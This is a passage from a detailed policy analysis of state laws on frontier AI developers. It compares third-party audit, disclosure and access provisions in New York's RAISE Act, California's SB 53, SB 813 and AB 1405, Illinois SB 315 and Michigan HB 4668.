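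It is less clear why legislators deleted the audit requirement. They were hearing objections, including a coalition letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* that singled out the annual audits as a source of "considerable friction and delay" and a barrier to new companies. The complaint about delay is weak, because the March text did not require developers to wait for an audit before releasing a model. Few startups would have qualified as large developers either, since the definition required having spent more than $100 million on computation for training frontier models. The letter may still have influenced legislators, but it doesn't prove why they acted.

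Print B still contained traces of the audit requirement. Developers had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, although no third party had a right to see the records or the model. The March text had required a protocol specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer was following it. Print B instead required a protocol that would "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the law, which makes little sense because the law places no duties on third parties.

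### What the governor's amendments changed

New York governors can sign a bill on the condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. According to MultiState, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its entire text with California's law. She and Bores compromised, and she signed the original bill on December 19, 2025. The changes followed in 2026 as S8828 and an Assembly companion. The companion, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the article that legislators had passed.

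The new article removed the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was one of the main standards a future auditor could have used to judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90% and removed coverage of smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model. For the heavier duties, they replaced the $100 million spending test with SB 53's threshold of more than $500 million in annual revenue.

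The sponsors won some concessions. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but the final agreement kept 72 hours. Developers must also explain in "detail" how they will "handle" risks, while California requires them to explain how they "approach" them. The amendments also created an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, to oversee the law. The office can adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements. It could perhaps use that power to make developers describe an outside evaluator's access more fully, but the power probably doesn't extend to ordering audits.

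### What the two laws kept

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | 2027 |
| Who must publish a frontier AI framework | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Disclosure about outside evaluators | Summary of how far they were involved | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule |
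| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both laws require large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two laws' framework requirements as identical. It overlooks that one law says "handle" where the other says "approach", but the difference may not matter in practice, since a company will probably write one framework for both states. Federal legislation could displace both laws.

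SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The summaries give the state some information about models the public hasn't seen, but the developers write them, and the office has no power under SB 53 to test the models itself.

### Why disclosure gives no right of entry

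A developer that lets no outsider test its new model can comply with both laws by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. The developer owes this disclosure to the public and the state. An evaluator who is refused access has no claim under either law, and neither law lets private parties sue.

A developer's own framework can make outside testing indirectly enforceable. For example, if the framework promises that an outside firm will test every new model for biological weapons risks before release, a developer that skips the test has broken its framework and could face a penalty. But the developer decides what to promise. It could commit to outside testing only "where appropriate", and it can change the framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The attorney general would also have to find out that a promised test never happened before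 seeking a penalty. The penalty may also encourage companies to promise less.

Disclosure can still put some pressure on developers, because journalists and customers can compare them, and a developer that reports no outside testing may look bad beside a rival that reports a lot. How well this works depends on how much detail developers must disclose, and California reduced that. The July text of SB 53 required a developer to disclose when and how much access an evaluator had before release, whether the evaluator was independent, and what limits the developer had put on the assessment or on what the evaluator could tell the public and officials. The final law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that gave a firm two days with the public version of a model and forbade it to publish could probably meet that requirement with one sentence.

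SB 53 also lost a protection for evaluators. The July version would have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside safety firms from reporting catastrophic risks or violations to the Attorney General. Legislators later limited the whistleblower rules to certain employees, and the committee noted in September that this would exclude auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Contracts may therefore restrict whom evaluators can tell about the dangers they find.

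### Later attempts, and Michigan HB 4668

Illinois enacted an annual audit requirement in 2026, and Gounardes tried to restore New York's in May of that year with a bill, S10373. The bill would add a yearly review by a "third party verifier" to the amended RAISE Act. In the accompanying memo, Gounardes argued that companies must follow their safety plans but "no mechanism exists to verify" that they do. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, a page tracking the bill, lists it and its Assembly companion in committee.

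The verifier would still check compliance with the developer's framework, not the framework's adequacy, but the review would be broader than in SB 53's July text. Besides compliance and the clarity of the framework's wording, the verifier would examine whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public or officials about catastrophic risk conflicted with the findings.

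S10373 also has stricter rules on independence. The developer could not make payment depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial stake in the other. From 2029, only verifiers accredited by the state office could do the work. The office would have until July 2028 to write rules on accreditation, trade secrets and the "level of access" that developers must provide. The bill itself guarantees unredacted documents and other reasonably necessary materials, so access to a model would depend on the office's rules. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days, and the full report would be exempt from public records requests. A developer that failed to comply could face the RAISE Act's penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

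Michigan's House Bill 4668, which Representative Sarah Lightner introduced in June 2025, resembles the July version of SB 53. It would require large developers to publish a safety and security protocol and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they follow it. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. It lapses if it does not pass before Michigan's two-year legislative session ends that month.

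## Illinois SB 315: the first enacted audit mandate

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Most of the law follows California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Its main addition is the audit clause, section 10(d), which began as a close copy of the one in SB 1047. The final text is Public Act 104-0538, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

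### Which developers need an audit, and when

The audit requirement applies to large frontier developers. In Illinois, as in California and New York, these are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents, but they don't need an auditor.

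The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The duty to publish a frontier AI framework starts on the same day, so an auditor hired that January would have at most a few weeks of compliance with Illinois law to examine. But the auditor would probably find older records, because California has required large developers to follow published frameworks since the start of 2026.

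A developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer could hire a firm in December 2028 and receive the report in mid-2029. As under SB 1047, the audit is not tied to a model's release.

### Competence, financial interest and payment

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, although read literally, the requirement doesn't oblige any of them to take part in the audit. The stricter July 2025 version of SB 53 required a technical expert on the audit team.

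Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's results. This clearly improves on SB 1047, which required independence without defining it. The rules exclude an auditor who owns shares in the developer or earns a bonus for a clean report. They might not exclude one who also sells the developer consulting services, because the Act doesn't define "financial interest".

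The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and it can hire a different firm the next year if it dislikes the report. No state agency approves auditors or writes rules for them. The Act has no penalties for auditors, whereas SB 1047 would have fined auditors who broke its rules. An auditor who knowingly signed a false report in Illinois might still be liable under other laws.

### Do "materials" include the model?

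The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. This clearly covers the full framework and reports on new models. It almost certainly covers internal test records and logs, because without them an auditor can't tell whether the developer followed its framework. The Act doesn't say whether the auditor may interview staff, inspect the developer's computer systems or query the model.

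A developer that wanted to offer only documents could point to the clause's next sentence, on security protocols. It lets the developer restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials", all of which are ways of handling documents.

Auditors have a fairly good case for interviewing employees, even though employees aren't "materials" in the ordinary sense. The audit report has to assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. An organization chart won't show that, so a developer that refused all interviews would make this part of the report very hard to write.

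An auditor has a weaker argument for querying the model. Section 10(f) bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the audit covers all of section 10. If a developer has published a claim that its model can't help an untrained person make a biological weapon, the auditor could argue that checking the claim requires trying the model. The developer would reply that its own test records are enough. The Act does make access easier to grant, because giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it and so doesn't trigger the duty to publish a report on it. But this provision doesn't require anyone to grant access. An auditor would have even more trouble showing that a compliance audit requires a copy of the weights.

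The Act names nobody to settle these disputes, and an auditor can't sue under it. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary access doesn't meet the audit requirement in section 10(d). The auditor can also note the refusal of access in the report, which must describe the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed.

### Security protocols

Developers may impose security protocols to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The Act specifically allows limits on notes and copies, on-site review and confidentiality requirements. It doesn't require the protocols to be reasonable or proportionate. A protocol that made the audit impossible would presumably violate the auditor's right of access, but one that only slowed it would be harder to challenge. A ban on taking notes, for example, would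 seriously inconvenience an auditor, who has to explain each material deviation and the reasons for it.

Confidentiality terms could also stop an auditor from warning the state about a danger. The Act's whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of safety incidents, but don't appear to cover outside auditors. The auditor also has no duty to send the state anything, since the developer does that.

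### What the auditor checks

The audit tests compliance with section 10. The auditor doesn't have to check compliance with the duty to report incidents, which is in section 15, or the whistleblower rules, which are in section 20. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memo from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), is therefore slightly too broad in describing the audit as one of compliance with the Act's obligations.

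Section 10 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards the developer then applies, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The developer decides what to promise on each subject, including the use of outside assessors, on which it can promise as little as it can under SB 53.

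Under SB 315, the developer largely writes the standard for its own audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. The law firm Akerman called the bill "intentionally modest", while Duball and White wrote in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* that it might be the most stringent state statute yet. Both descriptions are fair because the other states require so little outside checking.

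Section 10 does contain some duties that the developer can't write for itself. It has to:

- review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new or substantially modified model;
- send the state regular summaries of its internal-use risk assessments, as SB 53 also requires;
- redact only what the Act allows;
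- avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

This makes the audit broader than the one in SB 53's July text. In the earlier example, a developer promised a biological weapons test and spent only an afternoon on it. An Illinois auditor could report the developer's published summary as misleading if it called the testing extensive, but would have little to object to if it described the afternoon's work accurately.

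The required assessment of internal controls comes closest to a judgment of quality. An auditor might find, for instance, that the safety team has no power to delay a release that violates the framework. But that finding concerns the company's ability to keep its promises, and the auditor has no duty to assess whether keeping those promises would prevent a catastrophe.

### The audit report and the state's redacted copy

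The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls;
- the names of the audit staff, any conflicts of interest they have, and the firm's procedures for managing conflicts;
- the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed;
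- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The words "substantially" and "material" let the auditor leave out small failures. The developer has no duty to follow the recommendations.

The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The public should learn far more than it would have under SB 53's July text, which would have produced only anonymized findings.

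The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why. If state officials ask for the report, section 10(d) entitles them only to a version with the same redactions, so the Act gives them no right to see more of it than the public does.

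Section 15(f) exempts "any unredacted version" of a report held by the state from public records requests, along with the auditor's notes and work papers, although no other part of the Act would give the state an unredacted report. Legislators may have been thinking of reports that a developer hands over voluntarily or that the Attorney General obtains in a lawsuit. The exemption may also be left over from negotiations, because the first version of the audit clause gave officials nearly complete access.

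An official who suspects excessive redactions can't check by asking for the full text, but the next year's auditor could check the redactions, because section 10 limits them and the developer has to keep the original. A developer that redacted too much might also face a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document.

### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can enforce the audit requirement, through a civil action. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply to a developer that skips the audit, fails to publish or send a compliant report, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. They apply even if nobody was harmed, which makes a missed audit much easier to punish than under SB 1047.

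A $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the requirement covers, and negligible for the largest. A developer expecting a damning report might prefer the fine to the publicity, although skipping the audit would attract publicity too.

Section 25, which sets these penalties, has no daily penalty for a continuing violation. Section 18, which requires large developers to file a yearly statement of their owners and contacts from 2027, lets the emergency agency fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. Because legislators included a daily penalty there but not in section 25, a court would probably treat a missed annual audit as a single violation, however long it lasted. A developer that skipped both the 2028 and 2029 audits would then owe at most $4 million. The Attorney General could seek separate penalties by arguing that a developer with no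 audit has also failed to publish the report and to send it to the state, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

### Accepting a federal equivalent

Section 17 lets a developer satisfy the Illinois Act by complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the emergency agency has designated. To qualify, the federal measure must:

- set incident-reporting duties that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter, though the reports need not go to Illinois;
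- be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways;
- require independent audits of large developers' risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter.

A developer that declares it will follow the federal measure counts as complying with Illinois law to the extent that it follows that measure. Breaking the federal rules then violates the Illinois Act. The penalty for that violation is unclear because section 25 doesn't list it among the failures that carry one.

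No federal measure described so far would qualify. The testing framework under the June 2026 executive order involves no private auditors, and the September accord between AI companies and President Trump isn't a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress with an audit clause modelled on section 10(d), is more likely to qualify.

### How the audit clause changed in May 2026

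Illinois legislators added the audit requirement late and settled its terms quickly. In February 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which had much the same framework duties as SB 315 but no audit clause. The bill followed California's model so closely that one line still referred to incident reports "to the State of California".

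Edly-Allen later backed SB 315, an unrelated bill that had sat idle for a year. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes months of hearings and private talks that involved OpenAI and Anthropic. On May 11, Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's whole text and included an audit clause. "We need to have outside reporting rather than reporting from within," she told Moore's outlet, Capitol News Illinois.

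A second amendment followed on May 19, and the Illinois General Assembly passed its version of the audit clause unchanged.

| | May 11 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Requirements for auditors | Follow best practices | Follow auditing standards and best practices; have demonstrated competence; no financial interest or results-based pay |
| Auditor's access | Unredacted materials "as necessary" | "All materials reasonably necessary", under any security protocols the developer sets |
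| State's access to the report on request | Redactions only where federal law requires them | The developer's usual redactions |
| Deadline for publishing the report | None | 30 days |
| Use of an equivalent federal regime | For incident reporting only; no federal audit needed | For the whole Act; federal audit needed |

According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026), later amendments responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the emergency agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supported the audits. This range of groups may explain why the changes helped both sides. Developers gained another year, security protocols and wider redactions, while auditors gained a broader right of access. The public gained rules on independence and a publication deadline. The state lost the most because it gave up its right to a nearly complete report.

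On May 21, Edly-Allen filed another amendment, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which deleted a passage about modified frontier models. The passage would have made an unrelated company that modifies a frontier model responsible for the new version, if it met the definition of a frontier developer, and would have excluded the original developer. The deletion makes it less clear who is responsible for modified versions.

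### Why the audit survived

The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110–0 on May 27, 16 days after the audit clause first appeared, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Several Republicans co-sponsored the bill, including the party's Senate leader, John Curran, who called it "a bold first step", according to Governing.

Support from OpenAI and Anthropic probably helped a great deal, since industry opposition had preceded the removal of the audit clauses in California and New York. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and a month before endorsing SB 315 it had backed the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, which would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Anthropic opposed that bill, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. In mid-May OpenAI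 told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield, according to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). It endorsed SB 315 the same week. SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee the day after SB 315 passed the Senate.

Both companies would prefer a single federal law but wanted the states' laws to match in the meantime. OpenAI told Moore that the laws in California, New York and Illinois were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach". The law firm Crowell & Moring makes a similar assessment in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

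This explains why the companies supported most of the bill, but not why they supported the audit, which the other two states don't require. They may have accepted the audit because it starts late, mostly checks whether they keep their own promises, and lets them control how auditors handle sensitive material. Anthropic had also written in 2024 that audits could work if the state implemented them well.

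### The argument over whether auditors exist

Trade groups objected mainly to the audit. In committee, a representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, told Schweikert that legislators were comfortable keeping the clause because they had found both small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could do the work.

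On June 2, Bos (2026) wrote to Pritzker on behalf of NetChoice, a technology trade association. In the letter, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos asked him to veto the bill, or at least to strike section 10(d) with an amendatory veto. An amendatory veto lets an Illinois governor return a bill with proposed changes. Bos argued that nobody had written auditing standards for frontier model safety or certified any auditors, so developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk a penalty of up to $3 million.

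Bos is right that the Act relies on standards that the field doesn't have yet, and it gives no agency the job of writing them. SB 1047 would have given an agency that job. But the letter's claim that the bill has no standards for what audits should assess is overstated, because the auditor checks compliance with section 10 and the Act lists what the report must contain. Checking whether a company ran a test it promised to run is ordinary work for an auditor, though two firms could still disagree about what counts as substantial compliance.

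The letter also warned that the cost would fall hardest on startups and drive AI development out of Illinois. The revenue threshold exempts startups from the audit until they earn more than $500 million a year. Leaving the state wouldn't obviously help a large developer, since section 10's duties aren't limited to companies located in Illinois.

CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), from another trade group, made a more practical proposal. It asked Illinois to first do a study, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do, of whether qualified auditors exist, what standards they would apply and whether the state should license them. A study could have improved the clause, especially on standards. The argument against waiting is that firms have little reason to build an audit practice before a law brings them customers. Illinois also left almost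 18 months between the signing and the first audits, though nobody has to use that time to write standards.

Both letters probably came too late. Pritzker had already written on social media on May 27 that he looked forward to signing the bill.

### Federal opposition and the timetable

Levi and colleagues note that Illinois enacted its law despite the Trump administration's opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers. In late 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the White House pressed a Utah lawmaker to drop a bill resembling California's law. The following month, Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) predicted that California's and New York's frontier laws would be the first targets, partly because the order concerned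 enacted laws and not pending bills. SB 315 has since been enacted too.

Edly-Allen took the order as proof that rich and powerful people had influenced Trump, according to IPM Newsroom's *Illinois leaders ‘won’t back down’ following Trump’s order limiting AI regulation*. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, responded that an executive order can't override state law, although Congress could. If a court struck down the audit clause, the rest of the Illinois Act could survive, because its provisions are severable.

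Illinois will put the Act into effect in stages:

- January 1, 2027: The Act takes effect. Large developers must file disclosure statements and pay fees that cover the cost of administering the law. The duties to publish reports on new models and to report safety incidents within 72 hours also begin.
- January 1, 2028: Large developers must have a published framework and start retaining auditors every year.
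- January 1, 2029: The emergency agency's first annual report to the legislature and governor is due. It must cover safety incidents and any changes to the Act that the agency recommends.

The agency doesn't have to discuss the audits in that report or compare their results. If it doesn't, readers will have to compare the redacted copies on the developers' websites themselves.

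## California SB 813 and AB 1405: approving auditors without requiring audits

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 lets a state agency designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), and under AB 1405 the same agency will keep a public registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires a developer to hire an IVO or auditor. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits from 2028 but will not approve the auditors. The California laws apply to AI systems of every kind, so the 10^26 computing threshold does not apply.

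### SB 813 in 2025: certification as a defense in court

SB 813 was originally about how long occupational therapists must keep client records (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced that text with a plan for private regulators called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs).

An MRO would have applied to the Attorney General for a three-year designation and submitted its own plan for auditing developers and reducing risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Attorney General could have approved or rejected the plan but not changed it. The MRO would then have certified developers that took "heightened care" to prevent injuries and property damage.

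Certification would have been voluntary, but if a certified model hurt someone, the developer could have used the certification as a defense against any claim except one for intentional misconduct. This would have given MROs considerable leverage, because they could have refused to certify a developer that wouldn't show them its test records or its model. Their work would also have come close to an adequacy assessment, since they would have had to judge whether a developer's care was good enough, though by standards they had written themselves.

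The staff analysis in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) called the reward "near total immunity". In one example, a company buys a certified driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not have held either the company or the developer liable. The analysis also warned that MROs competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become an MRO and thought only a handful of organizations would qualify.

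Consumer groups and industry both opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, and that victims shouldn't lose their rights if an MRO's standards were poor. Three advocacy groups objected to the liability shield and to giving public authority to private bodies. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the Attorney General's office had the technical expertise and found terms such as "heightened care" unclear. TechNet wanted California to rely on established standards bodies and feared that industry would have too little say.

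The lawyers' point is hard to rebut. When a court can weigh compliance with good standards, a careful developer already gets much of the shield's benefit, without the law protecting a careless one. But the shield would also have been a developer's main incentive to give an MRO access.

At the committee's hearing on April 29, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with contrary evidence. The committee passed the bill 10–0. The bill then stayed in the Senate Appropriations Committee until January 2026.

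### How the two bills came together in June 2026

| Text of SB 813 | Who approves the private bodies | What they do | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Certify developers' care | Defense against all but intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney General, under new regulations | Certify particular models and applications | Presumption that the developer took due care |
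| January 2026 | A new state commission | Carry out the risk plans they submitted | No special effect |
| June 2026 | A commission under a different agency | Assess models against "advanced safety standards" | No special effect |
| Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks, using methods they propose | Courts may consider an audit as evidence |

The January 2026 version dropped the presumption, renamed the private bodies IVOs and gave the job of designating them to a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The Senate passed the bill 31–7.

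AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had stalled by then. The Assembly approved it 62–4 in June 2025, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it that August. The Government Operations Agency had told the committee that the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

In June 2026 McNerney and Bauer-Kahan announced that they would make their bills work together. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the arrangement in its July 1 analysis, *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 would register the auditors, and the commission in SB 813 would write their standards and the rules for suspending them. SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 also became law.

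The commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard." Auditors would have used the first to check whether a model met California's legal requirements. The second was for models that substantially exceeded those requirements, and IVOs would have specialized in applying it. Its criteria included whether the measures against foreseeable risks were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate for the model's purpose. A public body would therefore have defined adequacy, which few of the other bills provide for.

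The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory or binding. TechNet objected to a state-specific definition of exceeding compliance while Ohio was considering its own IVO bill and Connecticut was considering a pilot program.

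By the end of August, legislators had removed the commission, both kinds of standards and the clause that made SB 813 depend on AB 1405. The cuts closely match the two groups' complaints, although the legislative record doesn't establish that the complaints were the reason for them. On August 30 the Assembly voted 67–6 to pass SB 813, and the Senate voted 37–0 to accept the Assembly's changes, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). AB 1405 passed the Senate 29–10 and the Assembly 60–6 the same day.

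### SB 813 as signed

The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write application requirements for IVOs, criteria for designating them, and procedures for suspending or removing them. It sets no date for the first designation.

An IVO must have demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing methods to assess them. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges them against criteria drawn from existing standards. The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts to help identify standards. It must report the groups' findings to the Legislature but has no deadline for doing so.

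The agency's criteria must at least cover an IVO's ability to assess a model "in operation". This wording suits products already on the market. It is less clear whether it includes a model that the developer has trained but not released, the stage at which finding a problem could help most.

Legislators loosened the independence rules late in the process. An earlier version barred an IVO from having any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The final law keeps the ban on operational and management dependence but lets the IVO accept payment from that company at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. This is realistic, because the state isn't offering to pay. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says the law codifies a main recommendation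 of the governor's expert group. Allowing these payments weakens that claim, because the group had defined independence as a lack of commercial entanglement with developers.

The definitions are also inconsistent. An IVO is a kind of "AI auditor", defined as someone who conducts audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. But under another section, an IVO can register with the agency without conducting such audits. The agency can probably resolve this in its criteria, but an organization that only tests models for dangerous capabilities can't yet be sure it qualifies.

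Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance, starting no sooner than a year after designation. The report doesn't have to include what the IVO found at any developer.

A little of the original legal incentive remains. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do, so it gives developers only a modest reason to hire an IVO.

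### AB 1405: a registry of auditors

AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to open an online registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

The definition of "covered audit" changed shortly before the final votes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes the 2025 version, in which a covered audit was one that a state statute required. The committee noted that no statute required one, so the law would have applied to no audits until legislators passed a mandate. Amendments of August 25, 2026, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), redefined a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". This includes audits that a company commissions voluntarily. If a large developer hires a firm in 2029 to check whether the developer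 follows the framework it published under SB 53, the firm will have to register. An outside lab that only tests how well a model answers questions about viruses probably won't have to. The Transparency Coalition therefore overstates the law's scope when it describes the law as a ban on all unregistered AI audits.

To register, an auditor submits contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and a procedure that names the standards it uses. The agency publishes this information with a registration number and a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditor. There is no exam or minimum qualification, though the agency may adopt further professional standards. Registration is therefore much weaker evidence of competence than designation as an IVO.

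The annual fee can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the program. If 20 auditors registered and the agency tried to recover the low end of its cost estimate from them, each would owe $250,000 a year. The agency may charge less, but taxpayers would cover the difference. Each auditor's share would be smaller if many firms registered to audit ordinary business software.

#### Independence and conduct

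A registered auditor may not:

- audit a company if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
- evaluate a system or control that it materially designed or operated for the company;
- assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months;
- let staff seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.

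These rules are clearer than those in Illinois, where an auditor might be able to check its own consulting work. But they are weaker in one respect than the 2025 version of AB 1405, because they no longer include its one-year ban on auditors taking a job with the company after an audit.

Licensed accountants still have to register, but they satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards.

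The auditor gives its report to the company. The report must cover the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence, any deficiencies and possible remedies, and whether the company followed its internal safety protocols. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. Auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards, though there may be few for frontier model safety. In August 2026, legislators qualified this requirement so that it applies only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

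#### Complaints, confidentiality and penalties

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, and it must keep the complaint until ten years after the auditor's registration ends. If the agency finds a violation by a licensed accountant, it sends the complaint to the California Board of Accountancy.

The 2025 version strictly limited when auditors could reveal a client's confidential information. They could answer a subpoena or an official inquiry, for example, but had no general permission to approach the state on their own. Legislators deleted that section in August 2026, so contracts will now govern confidentiality, and a developer can still write strict terms into them. The law stops audit firms from silencing employees who report the firm's own violations, but it doesn't protect reports about the developer.

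AB 1405 sets no fines. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after notice and a chance to correct the problem, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General. Removal applies only to registered auditors, and AB 1405 includes no penalty for conducting covered audits without registering. The Attorney General might be able to use California's general law against unfair business practices.

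### What an approved auditor may see

Neither law gives an approved auditor a right of access. SB 813 expressly does not require a developer to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California. AB 1405 mentions access only where it requires an auditor's report to include any material gaps in the "evidence, information, systems, or access available". If a developer shows a registered auditor only its public documents, the auditor must record that limitation in the report, but only the developer is sure to receive it.

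Approval would give auditors access to a developer only if legislators passed another law. That law would need to specify which developers must be audited, list what they must show the auditor, set confidentiality terms and attach a penalty. The audit clause that legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025 did much of this. If they restored it, AB 1405 would automatically apply to the audits, because checking a developer's compliance with its safety protocol would be a covered AI audit. The auditor would still have only a weak claim to access the model itself. The restored clause would not specifically benefit IVOs unless it required developers to use them.

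A June 2026 proposal from Anthropic would go much further than SB 813 or AB 1405 by having an independent evaluator assess the adequacy of a developer's risk report, with the access needed to do so. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes it, the proposal would require developers to give the evaluator the unredacted report, access to their most capable models, and reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator would publish a review of the report's rigor and could disagree with the developer about the level of risk. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns.

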